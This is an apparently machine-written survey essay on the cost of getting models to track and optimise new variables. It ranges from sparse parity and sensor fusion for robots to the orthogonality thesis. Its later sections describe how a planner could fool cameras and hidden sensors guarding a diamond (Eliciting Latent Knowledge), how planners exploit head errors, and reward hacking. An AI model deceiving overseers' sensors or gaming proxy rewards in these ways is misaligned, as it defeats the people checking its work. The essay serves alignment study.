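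Real networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many network designs on up to 30 bits with up to $k = 4$ hidden positions, and every design succeeded with some settings within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as the number of bits to a power proportional to $k$. The error usually stayed near that of guessing for most of training, then suddenly fell to zero, although the weights had been making steady progress throughout. Someone estimating the cost from a smooth curve, such as the transfer law, could therefore give up shortly before the model succeeded.

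*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients can learn a parity of $k$ among $d$ bits from about $d^{k-1}$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 examples for three bits among 100 and $10^{18}$ for ten. A variable that needs only about 100 labels in principle may need far more in practice if the learner gets a fresh label at every step.

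A single wrong label can spoil the result of Gaussian elimination. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a random batch of 100 is entirely correct about once in 38,000 tries, so a computer can keep trying new batches. With 1,000 bits, it would need about $10^{46}$ tries. Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that noisy parities with few hidden positions are hard for every algorithm, but nobody has proved it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) points out that two standard methods for predicting a problem's difficulty fail in algebraic settings like this one, and leaves finding a better method as an open problem.

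Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) need more caution, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithms take time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for $n$ variables, only slightly less than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the lower bounds built on ETH survive in slightly weaker form under an older, unproved conjecture from 1990. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that the refutations show the value of bounds that rest on no hypothesis. The statistical query bound for parity is one of these.

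The search is much shorter if the model already computes part of the answer. If a representation contains the parity of nine of the ten hidden bits, only 91 positions remain for the tenth, and each takes one simple test. An engineer could teach the model one position at a time, using labels for the first hidden bit, then for the parity of the first two, then the first three, and so on. This would take fewer than 1,000 tests in total instead of 17 trillion. Writing those intermediate labels for a parity requires already knowing the hidden positions, but people often know the intermediate steps for physical quantities, such as the distance needed to calculate a force.

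## Adding a sensor when the inputs do not determine the variable

When the inputs do not determine the target variable, searching, labelling and retraining cannot bring the error below a certain level. Reducing it further requires another source of measurements. This fourth case of remoteness includes the terrestrial water storage that Aurora's heads failed to predict. It differs from finding ten hidden bits among 100, where the search is vast but the input contains the answer.

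### How low the error can go

Suppose that the target $Y$ is a yes-or-no variable, with both answers equally likely, and that the inputs $X$ carry 0.3 bits of information about it. The uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit without the inputs and $H(Y \mid X) = 0.7$ bits with them. *Fano's inequality* converts this remaining uncertainty into an error rate. Let $\hat Y$ be any prediction computed from $X$, and let $e$ be the probability that it is wrong. By the data-processing inequality, the prediction leaves at least as much uncertainty about $Y$ as $X$ does. Anyone who has the prediction needs only to hear whether it is wrong to know $Y$, and that news is worth at most $h(e)$ bits. Therefore

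$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid \hat Y) \le h(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Since $h(0.19)$ is about 0.7, every method will err at least about 19 percent of the time, regardless of its architecture or how many labels it trains on.

The lowest achievable error can be higher than the bound. If $X$ is a copy of $Y$ that is wrong 19 percent of the time at random, the best predictor reaches the bound. But $X$ also carries 0.3 bits if it reveals $Y$ completely in 30 percent of cases and gives no information about it in the rest. The best predictor then has to guess in 70 percent of cases and is wrong in half of those, so its overall error is 35 percent.

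For a continuous variable, no model using only the existing inputs can have an average squared error below the variance that remains once those inputs are known. In the least-squares formula for linear probes, more labels shrink the excess error $\sigma^2 d/n$ but not the noise $\sigma^2$, which includes any variation in the variable that the inputs do not determine.

The same arithmetic shows what a new sensor $S$ has to contribute, because information adds up as

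$$I(X, S; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(S; Y \mid X)$$

An error rate of 5 percent requires at least $1 - h(0.05) \approx 0.71$ bits of information about the variable, so the sensor must supply at least 0.41 bits that $X$ lacks. A second camera beside the first might supply almost none of that missing information, even if its pictures are very sharp.

### Sensors that only supply labels

The finished model has to work without a sensor that only supplies labels, so such a sensor is enough if the model's other inputs determine the variable well.

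Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TaF-Foundation*, used a force sensor to label data from robots' touch sensors. Some of these touch sensors film a soft pad as it deforms, while others measure changes in a magnetic field, in pressure or in electrical resistance. The researchers built a rig that presses, slides and rolls probes of more than 200 shapes against a touch sensor while a commercial force sensor records three forces and three torques. The rig produced 101 million labelled frames from 24 touch sensors without hand labelling, though the team had to correct the force sensor's offset before each run. They recorded both signals during the same contact because an earlier method, which used separate, matching contacts, risked mismatches between touch and force.

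After training, the network needs only the touch signal. On objects held back from training, a head on the frozen network estimated each component of the force with a typical error of 2.3 newtons. A second head also received four earlier touch frames and four earlier readings from the force sensor, and its error was 1.2 newtons. The earlier touch frames may explain some of the improvement, but the force readings probably helped too.

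### Attaching a permanent input

If a sensor stays in place, its signal must be converted into a form that the pretrained model can use. Engineers usually place two networks between the sensor and the model. A *sensor encoder* turns the raw signal into vectors, and an *adapter* converts those into the kind the model already processes. Engineers then train on paired data, which consists of recordings of the new signal together with the model's usual inputs and the correct output.

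Early vision-language models made this design common. LLaVA, released in 2023, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, and the adapter in its first version was a single linear layer. A linear layer that maps image vectors of 1,024 numbers to language model vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4.2 million weights, which is 0.06 percent of the number in a language model with 7 billion weights.

The adapter was tiny, but the paired dataset was large. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, used 665,000 examples of images with questions and answers to tune the joined model. In *Learning What Matters* (2025), Chandhok, Yang and colleagues found that much of this data was redundant. Training on a random fifth of the examples gave 95 percent of the full dataset's performance, and training on a fifth chosen from the skills on which the model was improving fastest gave 98.8 percent. A fifth is still 133,000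 examples, and OpenAI had already trained CLIP's encoder on 400 million captioned pictures.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, needed much less new data relative to its pretraining. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new network to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene. This took under 62 hours of robot recordings, about 0.006 percent as much video as the pretraining. Nobody had to label the recordings, because the arm's own sensors gave the position, orientation and grip of its hand, the change in these readings between successive frames gave the action, and the encoder's representation of the next frame served as the correct output. The new network was still large, with 300 million parameters, nearly a third as many as the encoder.

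The system receives a picture of the goal for each task. It uses the new network to predict the results of many possible movements, then makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal picture's representation. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. The comparison model, Octo, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent, although it had been pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then fine-tuned on the whole dataset from which the 62 hours came. V-JEPA 2 was weaker at grasping the box alone (25 percent), which requires precise control of the gripper.

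V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting its own representations, the approach that erased a relevant bit in Pendharkar's experiments. Its success on the robot tasks indicates that it kept enough information about the arm and the objects to do them.

Assran and colleagues also ran into a variable that the inputs did not determine. The robot's commands are relative to its base, which was often outside the camera's view. The picture then did not show which direction on screen was "forward" for the arm, and the predictions got worse. The team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked well. Moving the camera took little effort and supplied the missing information, which more video from the old position might not have done.

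### Adding touch to robots that can see

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. The images often do not determine the state of a contact. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, point out that two situations can look alike but call for different movements, for example because the object is slipping in one of them. They added touch to π0.5, a pretrained model of this type, using a frozen touch encoder called T3 and a new network. The part of π0.5 that chooses movements can read from this new network. They trained the combined model on 50 demonstrations per task, each with synchronised video, touch and movement.

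Other teams used very different amounts of paired data. *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a robot model on about 3,000 hours of recordings with touch, then fine-tuned it on 50 or 100 demonstrations per task with two sensors that were new to it. *OmniVTLA* (2025) trained a touch encoder on 135,000 matched samples of touch, images and text from 56 objects. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) used no training and gave a frozen GPT-6 model touch readings and two demonstrations in its prompt.

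| System | Paired data | Success without touch | Success with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 agent, simulation | 2 demonstrations per task | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| SimpleTouch, simulation | 50 demonstrations per task | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| SimpleTouch, real robots | 50 demonstrations per task | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| FTP-1, new sensors | 50 or 100 demonstrations per task | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| OmniVTLA, inserting a peg | 135,000 samples for the encoder | 50.0% (baseline model) | 83.3% |

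The tasks differ, so the rows cannot be compared with one another. Within a row, touch may not account for the whole gain, because the models with touch often have other extra parts. SimpleTouch isolates the effect of touch better on four of its simulated tasks, where the extended model scored 39.0 percent with no touch signal and 74.3 percent with the full signal. The GPT-6 agent gained more from the demonstrations than from touch. Without demonstrations, it succeeded in 3 percent of trials using vision alone and 6 percent with touch.

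How engineers connect a sensor can matter as much as whether they add one. The T3 encoder represents each touch image with 197 vectors. When Yang and colleagues passed on only the vector that summarises the image, success on the four tasks fell from 74.3 percent to 57.5 percent. Allowing T3's weights to change lowered success from 74.3 percent to 70.5 percent, probably because training on only 50 demonstrations distorted what the encoder had learned. *CoRA-VTLA* (2026) similarly reports 73.3 percent success for its own design and 50 percent for a simpler way of feeding in the same sensors.

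Adding a sensor can make a robot worse if its signal is badly connected to the model. An earlier design that fine-tuned T3 and used only the summary vector averaged 45.2 percent success on SimpleTouch's six simulated tasks, slightly less than π0.5 without touch. It lifted a can in 26 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent for π0.5. Extra information lowers the minimum achievable error, but a network trained on 50 demonstrations can remain far above that minimum, and the new signal can disrupt what the network already did well.

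One precaution is to leave the pretrained model unchanged. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two kinds of design. Some adapt the pretrained model to treat touch like its original inputs, and others keep touch in a separate module so that it cannot disturb the existing representation. In *VLA-Touch*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2025) keep touch fully separate from the robot model, which chooses a movement without it. A small controller then corrects the movement using the touch signal.

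### When nobody has trained an encoder

SimpleTouch uses 50 demonstrations per task, which would take 25 minutes to record if each lasted 30 seconds. That doesn't include the earlier training of T3 and π0.5, the models it builds on. T3 had already been trained on data from 13 touch sensors and 11 tasks, according to *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026).

Yuan and colleagues also added the same touch network to a version of π0.5 without the 3,000 hours of pretraining, and fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations. It succeeded in 15 percent of trials, the same rate as π0.5 without touch, while the fully pretrained version reached 46.6 percent. Each figure rests on only 60 trials, but the difference is large.

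The 3,000 hours also contained a lot of ordinary robot practice, which could have produced the gain without touch. To test this, Yuan and colleagues pretrained another version on the same recordings with the touch signals removed, and added touch only during fine-tuning. Its success rate was 37.5 percentage points lower on the two tasks with one of the new sensors. In simulation, with a familiar sensor, practice mattered more and accounted for nearly half of the total gain. Extra training on the same robot recordings without touch raised π0.5 from 49.2 to 57.0 percent, while the version pretrained with touch scored 66.7 percent.

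SimpleTouch scored higher than FTP-1 on the same six simulated tasks without the 3,000 hours of touch pretraining, so pretraining a whole robot model on touch is not always necessary, and a good encoder may be enough. But SimpleTouch has not been tested in the same way on sensors absent from its encoder's training data, where pretraining made the most difference for FTP-1.

The starting point is worse for signals that few people have collected. *MEG-GPT* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a pretrained model for magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity by measuring the weak magnetic fields around the head. The researchers first had to design a way to turn the continuous signal into tokens, then trained the model on about 2.8 billion time points recorded from 612 people resting with their eyes closed. When inferring a person's mental state from the signal, the model raised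 accuracy over simpler methods from 0.54 to 0.59 for new recording sessions and from 0.41 to 0.49 for new people. These gains are useful but modest for a project that needed hundreds of brain scans before anyone could connect the signal to anything else.

### Replacing one device with another

A model that depends on a sensor may need new data whenever someone replaces that sensor. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* warns that touch models can fail even when moved between two units of the same product, because of small manufacturing differences.

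In *BIDETA*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a frozen touch encoder to recognise 16 household objects from one sensor's images. It was right 71.8 percent of the time on that sensor, but between 6 and 9 percent of the time on six other sensor products, where guessing would score about 6 percent. The objects were the same, but the other sensors' images looked too different for the classifier to recognise them.

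The encoder had kept the information. With the encoder still frozen, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to 80 labelled images per object from each new sensor, and it scored about 76 percent. The objects were still linearly readable, but in different directions of the representation. The researchers' complete method also compares the unlabelled test images with one another, so that similar readings tend to get the same answer. It reached 62 percent with eight labelled images per object (128 per sensor) and 86 percent with 80 (1,280 per sensor). Collecting that many images takes little effort for someone who has the objects at hand.

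For quantities such as force, the labels have to come from another instrument. Jiang and colleagues kept three of their 24 touch sensors out of pretraining, then adapted the network to them by training new input modules and the head while keeping the rest frozen. The full adaptation set had 72,000 labelled frames, or ten minutes of recording per sensor, and the smallest subset had 3,600, or 30 seconds per sensor. Averaged over all the tests, their network had a lower error than the other touch encoders, although one encoder did better on some tests with the least data. With one of the newly adapted sensors, a robot successfully wiped a board in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the best alternative.

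A robot can thus work without a force sensor, but its owner needs one again for a few minutes each time a new kind of touch sensor arrives. This is still easier than matching touch sensors directly. *TactX* (2026) explains that direct matching requires different sensors to meet the same contact at comparable positions and under comparable conditions, which is difficult with irregular objects. Matching every pair among 24 touch sensors would also take 276 sets of paired recordings, whereas pairing each with a force sensor takes 24. *Cross-Sensor Touch Generation* (2025) also avoids pairing touch sensors, by translating one sensor's image into the depth of the dent and then into the image a second sensor would produce, but this works only for sensors that record the shape of the contact.

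Sometimes a few labels from the new device do harm. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, took a small network that measures a fetus's head in ultrasound images and moved it from hospital machines, which typically cost $50,000 to $200,000, to a handheld probe that costs $1,350. They fine-tuned it on hand-drawn outlines of the head in the probe's images, and tested it on 18 patients whose own images they had left out of the training:

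| Handheld images used for fine-tuning | Average error against hand-drawn outlines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.49 mm |
| 2 | 11.79 mm |
| 4 | 10.59 mm |
| 8 | 9.53 mm |
| 16 | 9.53 mm |
| 27 | 8.67 mm |

Training on two images for 600 steps fitted the network to those two heads but degraded what it had learned from about 800 hospital images. The damage gradually disappeared with larger sets, but even 27 images produced no statistically significant improvement over the network without this training. The network had only 130,000 parameters and no broad pretraining, so a large pretrained model might behave differently. Fewer training steps might also have limited the harm from two images.

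Two much simpler changes had larger effects. The handheld images are taller than they are wide, unlike the hospital ones, and squashing them to fit the network's input raised the error against hospital measurements from about 16 to 49 mm. Keeping the proportions avoided this without any training. Gao and colleagues also found that the network's measurements were smaller than the sonographer's, by similar amounts, for all ten patients who had both. Adding a constant estimated from the other patients to each patient's measurement reduced the average disagreement from 8.1 to 3.5 mm. A constant can be estimated from very little data, whereas fine-tuning adjusts thousands of weights and can easily overfit a few images.

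The same constant did not bring the results closer to the measurements in the hospital records, which the same sonographer had made on the same day with a hospital machine. The hand-drawn outlines differed from those records by 10.4 mm on average, so a network that reproduced the outlines perfectly would still appear wrong by that much. More outlines of the same kind would not reduce this error, because it comes from disagreement between the two sets of measurements.

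## Using the new variable as a goal

A model that tracks soil moisture does not yet try to change it. To turn the model into an agent, a designer adds a *planner*, a search procedure that proposes sequences of actions, runs the model to predict where each one leads, and chooses the sequence with the best predicted value of the target variable. The claim that this is easy for almost any variable rests on three premises:

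1. Most of an agent's competence comes from its model of the world, and the same model serves every goal.
2. A goal adds only a target, which scores the predicted outcomes.
3. Adding a target takes little data and computation.

If all three hold, a designer can join nearly any goal to a highly capable system at little extra cost.

Some planners already work this way, such as the robot planner for V-JEPA 2, which aims for a goal picture. V-JEPA 2 is a *latent world model*, meaning it predicts how actions change its representation of the scene. According to *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), one such model can serve many goals because a new goal requires only a new picture and no training. A head can also supply the score. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a small classifier on a frozen encoder to predict whether a robot has completed its task. For catching a ball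 in a cup, *DWM* (2026) trained a two-layer network on 8,000 sequences generated by the world model, each labelled as a success or a failure.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, changed the goal of a trained world model without retraining it, running all the experiments on a laptop. The agent moves through two rooms connected by a door. Its planner originally minimised the squared distance between the predicted representation and the goal image's representation, and the agent reached only 13 of 50 goals that were a hundred steps away. That distance was misleading when the goal was far away, because it fell slightly as the agent moved further from the goal. A linear probe fitted to 350 positions recovered the agent's location with an $R^2$ of 0.99. When the planner used the distance between probed locations instead, the agent reached 44 of the 50 goals. It reached 49 when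 the planner used a small head trained to estimate the number of steps between two images, probably because this estimate included the detour around the wall.

These results support the third premise for variables that the representation already contains. They provide no evidence about variables that training has erased, like Pendharkar's bit, or that take a vast search to find, like a parity of ten hidden bits.

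### What the strong orthogonality thesis claims

Arbital, a reference website on AI alignment, distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues any given achievable goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in its reasoning. Arbital explains this by imagining that aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same factual questions, so it should be able to do at least as well.

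The thesis therefore compares two agents with the same goal. Let $P(U)$ be the difficulty of achieving goal $U$ for an agent that someone pays to pursue it, and $W(U)$ the difficulty for an agent that wants $U$ for its own sake. The strong thesis says that

$$W(U) \approx P(U)$$

The argument from pretrained models reaches a different conclusion. If $M$ is the difficulty of building and running the shared world model, it says that for nearly every goal

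$$W(U) \approx M$$

A goal that is hard for everyone can refute the claim that nearly any goal is easy to add, but it doesn't refute the strong thesis. Arbital's example is an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that scrambles any data into 512 seemingly random bits, and getting all zeros by trial and error would take about $10^{154}$ attempts. No payment would enable anyone to do this, so $P(U)$ and $W(U)$ are both enormous and the strong thesis still holds. The same is true of variables that take many labels, a long search or new instruments to track.

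The thesis also concerns all possible designs, and it holds if each goal has at least one suitable design. Arbital accepts that some architectures suit some goals badly. It gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so making it care about creating massive diamonds in the world would not be easy. A company that has already trained a model has one design, and a better design elsewhere doesn't make that model any less expensive to change.

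### Whether every goal allows the same efficiency

One objection is that keeping all goals available takes a lot of computation. A planner with a separate world model can change goals easily, but it has to simulate many futures before it acts. A typical search tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, with five predicted steps per sequence, so it runs the world model 45,000 times per plan. Developers often avoid this by training a *policy*, a network that maps a situation directly to an action in one pass. Its weights then mix knowledge of the world with the goal, so a new goal requires more training. A network trained from start to finish on one reward may also discard information that doesn't affect that reward. An efficient system would therefore give up some of its ability to switch goals, depending on how varied its work is.

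This objection is strong against the first two premises but weaker against the thesis. A designer who wants paperclips can build a specialised paperclip agent, which saves computation just as a specialised agent for any other goal would. Specialisation is a disadvantage for someone who wants to change the goal later.

In *orthogonality is expensive*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true if it means only that an agent with a given goal is physically possible. The commenter adds that arguments about AI risk often use a stronger claim, that a simple system with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes far more intelligent.

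*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* disputes that stronger claim. It accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible, but argues that they must keep spending computation to translate an everyday concept into the terms of whatever physics they discover, so they may lose to rivals that seek power or intelligence directly. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this handicap, which could be negligible compared with everything else a capable agent computes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values can't be fully separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This applies less well to a model pretrained on text or weather archives, which learns a lot that serves no particular need, although its training objective still affects what it keeps.

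Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the question of efficiency in the comments below Arbital's article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, asked whether the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent and have about the same technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap vanishes as agents become more sophisticated. But he thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was too high even if 50 percent efficiency was enough.

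Christiano suggested several ways the thesis could fail. An agent might have to put effort into suppressing internal processes that spread for their own sake, while an agent with no other goal could let them spread. Useful algorithms might naturally optimise sensory signals, so redirecting them to anything else would take a constant share of the agent's resources. Or the goal might have to influence even small-scale behaviour. If an agent devotes a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal, the goal can guide only fairly large units of behaviour, and a more complex goal would need a larger share. He thought these problems were more likely when the goal was human values than when it was paperclips.

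He also estimated how much a 5 percent disadvantage would matter in a race between two projects. Suppose that luck makes each project's productivity vary, with one standard deviation being a factor of two. The handicapped project then wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right) \approx 0.48$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Allowing for the chance of cooperation and other considerations, he put the overall loss at tenths of a percent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. Neither of them had measurements, and they disagreed mainly about how confident anyone should be. In any case, a gap of 5 percent is tiny beside the differences between variables in earlier sections, where one could need a hundred times as many labels as another.

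### Pointing the agent at the right variable

A defender of the easy-goal argument can reply that a capable agent will do the tracking itself. If it wants moist soil, it can buy sensors, bury them and train its own head on the readings. Arbital makes a similar point about curiosity, that an agent that wants only paperclips will still study electromagnetism if it expects the knowledge to yield more paperclips. This is a good reply to worries about labels and instruments, because the agent does the work instead of the designer.

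But the agent will do that work only if moist soil is already its goal. Before it has learned to measure the variable, something in its design has to determine which variable to learn to measure. This step is easy to miss in the paperclip story, because people already know what a paperclip is and the aliens can refuse to pay for anything else.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines this step using diamonds. It defines the amount of diamond in the world as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* explains that the authors chose a precisely defined goal to separate the difficulty of pointing an agent at something from that of describing complicated human values. They also allow the agent unlimited computing power, but still don't know how to write the program.

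AIXI-tl, for example, considers every program, up to a certain length and running time, that predicts its sensory input. One of the best predictors may well contain a detailed model of the world that includes diamonds, but there is no general rule for finding which part of an arbitrary program represents them. The designer knows only the meaning of the program's outputs, which are predicted camera signals and rewards. The goal could therefore be defined as maximising camera images of diamonds, but the agent could achieve that by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

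Suppose instead that the designer fixes the representation in advance, so that every hypothesis must describe a universe of simple, indivisible atoms, with the number 6 standing for carbon. The program can then easily count diamonds by looking for 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so no ordinary arrangement of simple atoms explains the agent's observations. The best remaining hypothesis is a giant computer, made of simple atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe around that computer and ignore the diamonds in ours.

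Humans handled the same discovery without trouble, by deciding that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. According to Arbital, there is no known formula for it, and the problem is likely to arise long before an agent discovers new physics, whenever the agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. Heads have the same weakness, because a head reads particular directions in one network's representation, and further training can move the variable to other directions.

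In the comments, Christiano doubts that the diamond example identifies the real difficulty. He argues that nobody would define a valuable thing by hand in terms of an agent's internal symbols. The agent would learn the concept from its perceptions, and could relearn it by the same method after a change in physics. This is a fair criticism. Training a head on labelled examples is such a method, and it doesn't require knowing how the model represents diamonds. But the examples may fit more than one concept, and Christiano later made that problem the centre of his own research.

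### When the labels fit two variables

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a planner searches for actions that score well. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The video would still look fine, even though the prediction model may represent what really happened in order to predict it.

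The obvious remedy is to add a head, which the researchers call a *reporter*, and train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?". People can supply labels for situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer. Let $s$ be the model's internal account of a situation, $v(s)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions. Two heads then fit the labels. The *direct translator*, $D(s)$, reports whether the diamond is present according to $s$. The *human simulator*, $H(v(s), a)$, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Whenever people are right, the two agree, so on correctly labelled training data

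$$\sum_i L\big(D(s_i), y_i\big) = \sum_i L\big(H(v(s_i), a_i), y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the label and $L$ measures the error. Both heads have the same training error, and nothing in the data favours the translator.

More labels of the same kind don't help. If the two heads give different answers in one situation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a situation. When people do label one, they will probably write down what they believe, so the label will match the human simulator's answer rather than the direct translator's. The planner adds to the problem by searching for situations that score well, including those in which the diamond is gone but looks safe.

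This can happen even if the truth is easy to read from the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models estimated fairly well whether their own answers were correct, and researchers found linear directions related to truth without using labels. These results suggest that a head could track the truth with little training, but they don't guarantee that a particular direction tracks truth where people would be mistaken.

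Christiano and colleagues agree that it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them. A more capable planner could find ways to fool every sensor, and the designers would then have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own system.

A more careful proposal is to hold some sensors back. The designers might put a scale under the diamond, leave its readings out of the model's training data, and show them only to the people who write the labels. A plan that deceives the camera but not the scale will then get a bad label. But a head can learn a larger human simulator, which also predicts the hidden sensors' readings and then works out what a person would conclude from all of them. This may not take much more computation than simulating someone who sees only the camera footage, particularly if the model can guess from people's past behaviour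 where they tend to put sensors. The planner would again have a reason to deceive all the sensors. Some tampering might also escape detection by any sensor.

Held-back sensors are still useful for testing. The scale's readings can show that a method has failed if nobody uses them in training or to choose between versions of the system. Each time the designers change the system in response to the readings, the scale becomes less independent as a test.

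The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a public contest for better training methods, which drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One prize-winning idea was to penalise heads whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed, while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". The Center's counterexample is a model that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes the situation it describes, so the direct translator's answers would be the ones that change abruptly.

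The Center found a counterexample to every main family of proposals. It looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. The counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the direct translator would be more natural for a head to learn, but they have no argument that it must be.

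### Heads under optimisation

A head trained on the right variable may still fail as a goal. Its occasional large errors barely affect its average accuracy on ordinary data, but a planner searches for the inputs with the highest scores, and these include inputs that the head scores far too high.

For example, a head might read a bell-shaped variable with mean 0 and variance 1 perfectly except on one input in 10,000, where it reads 10 too high. The average squared error is only 0.01, so $R^2$ is 0.99. A planner that tries 9,000 random candidates has a 59 percent chance of including at least one of these inputs. If it does, it will almost certainly choose one, because their readings average 10 and the highest true value among 9,000 candidates is usually a little under 4. The true value of the chosen input is 0 on average. With 90,000 candidates, the chance of including such an input is above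 99.9 percent, so searching for longer makes the result worse.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this decline with real planners. Their standard planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. On 148 problems that involve passing through a door in a wall, they carried out the best plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The model's predicted distance from the goal fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 52 percent of the problems it had solved at some point. Measures based on the model's predictions could barely distinguish the failed plans from the good ones.

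The score in this experiment was the distance to a goal picture, and the error came from the world model. A head that read the same predicted states would also have received incorrect inputs. Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model's validation error looked normal, but it predicted only half the distance that an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected data raised success to 82 percent.

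They also found a fix that doesn't change the world model. A small network infers the planned actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. The network trained in 4.5 minutes, and the method raised success to 76 percent.

Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports that a wider search improved success in a maze, one of the tasks without this problem. Even in the maze, a small search produced final candidates that included a successful plan in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2 percent.

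Singh's head for counting steps also failed on a second version of the world model, whose predictions were less accurate. Singh had trained the head on real images, but a planner applies it to predicted states, where its error was 74 percent higher. Training it on predicted states as well reduced that gap to 11 percent, but the planner still reached only 34 percent of distant goals, compared with 70 percent using the linear probe. The linear probe was less accurate in principle, but its errors on unfamiliar inputs were less severe.

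*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a formal definition of *reward hacking*, in which optimising a score that correlates with the true reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy. Singh's original planner came close to an extreme case of this, since the agent would have done better by standing still in 26 of its 37 failures, where it ended further from the goal than it began.

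In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that a head can remain useful after a model is optimised against it. They trained a language model with 12 billion parameters to retract or correct its false statements. The main part of the reward came from heads on a frozen copy of the original model. These heads had been trained to imitate the judgements of a larger model with web search. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using the larger model directly. The trained model made 58 percent fewer false statements when combined with a monitoring system and a choice among 32 attempts at each correction. The heads still ranked its corrections well after training.

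Freezing the copy probably helped, because the model in training could not change how the heads read its text. The model's starting point may have mattered too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, under a common training method, wrong rewards do little harm if they apply only to outputs that the model was very unlikely to produce at first. A model that changes gradually may therefore avoid errors that a wide search would find. Prasad and colleagues caution that with more optimisation, evading the heads could become easier than learning the intended behaviour. Apart from manual checks, they relied on the same larger model to evaluate the results, so they might not have noticed if the trained model had learned to make false statements that the larger one accepts.

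### The price of specifying a variable

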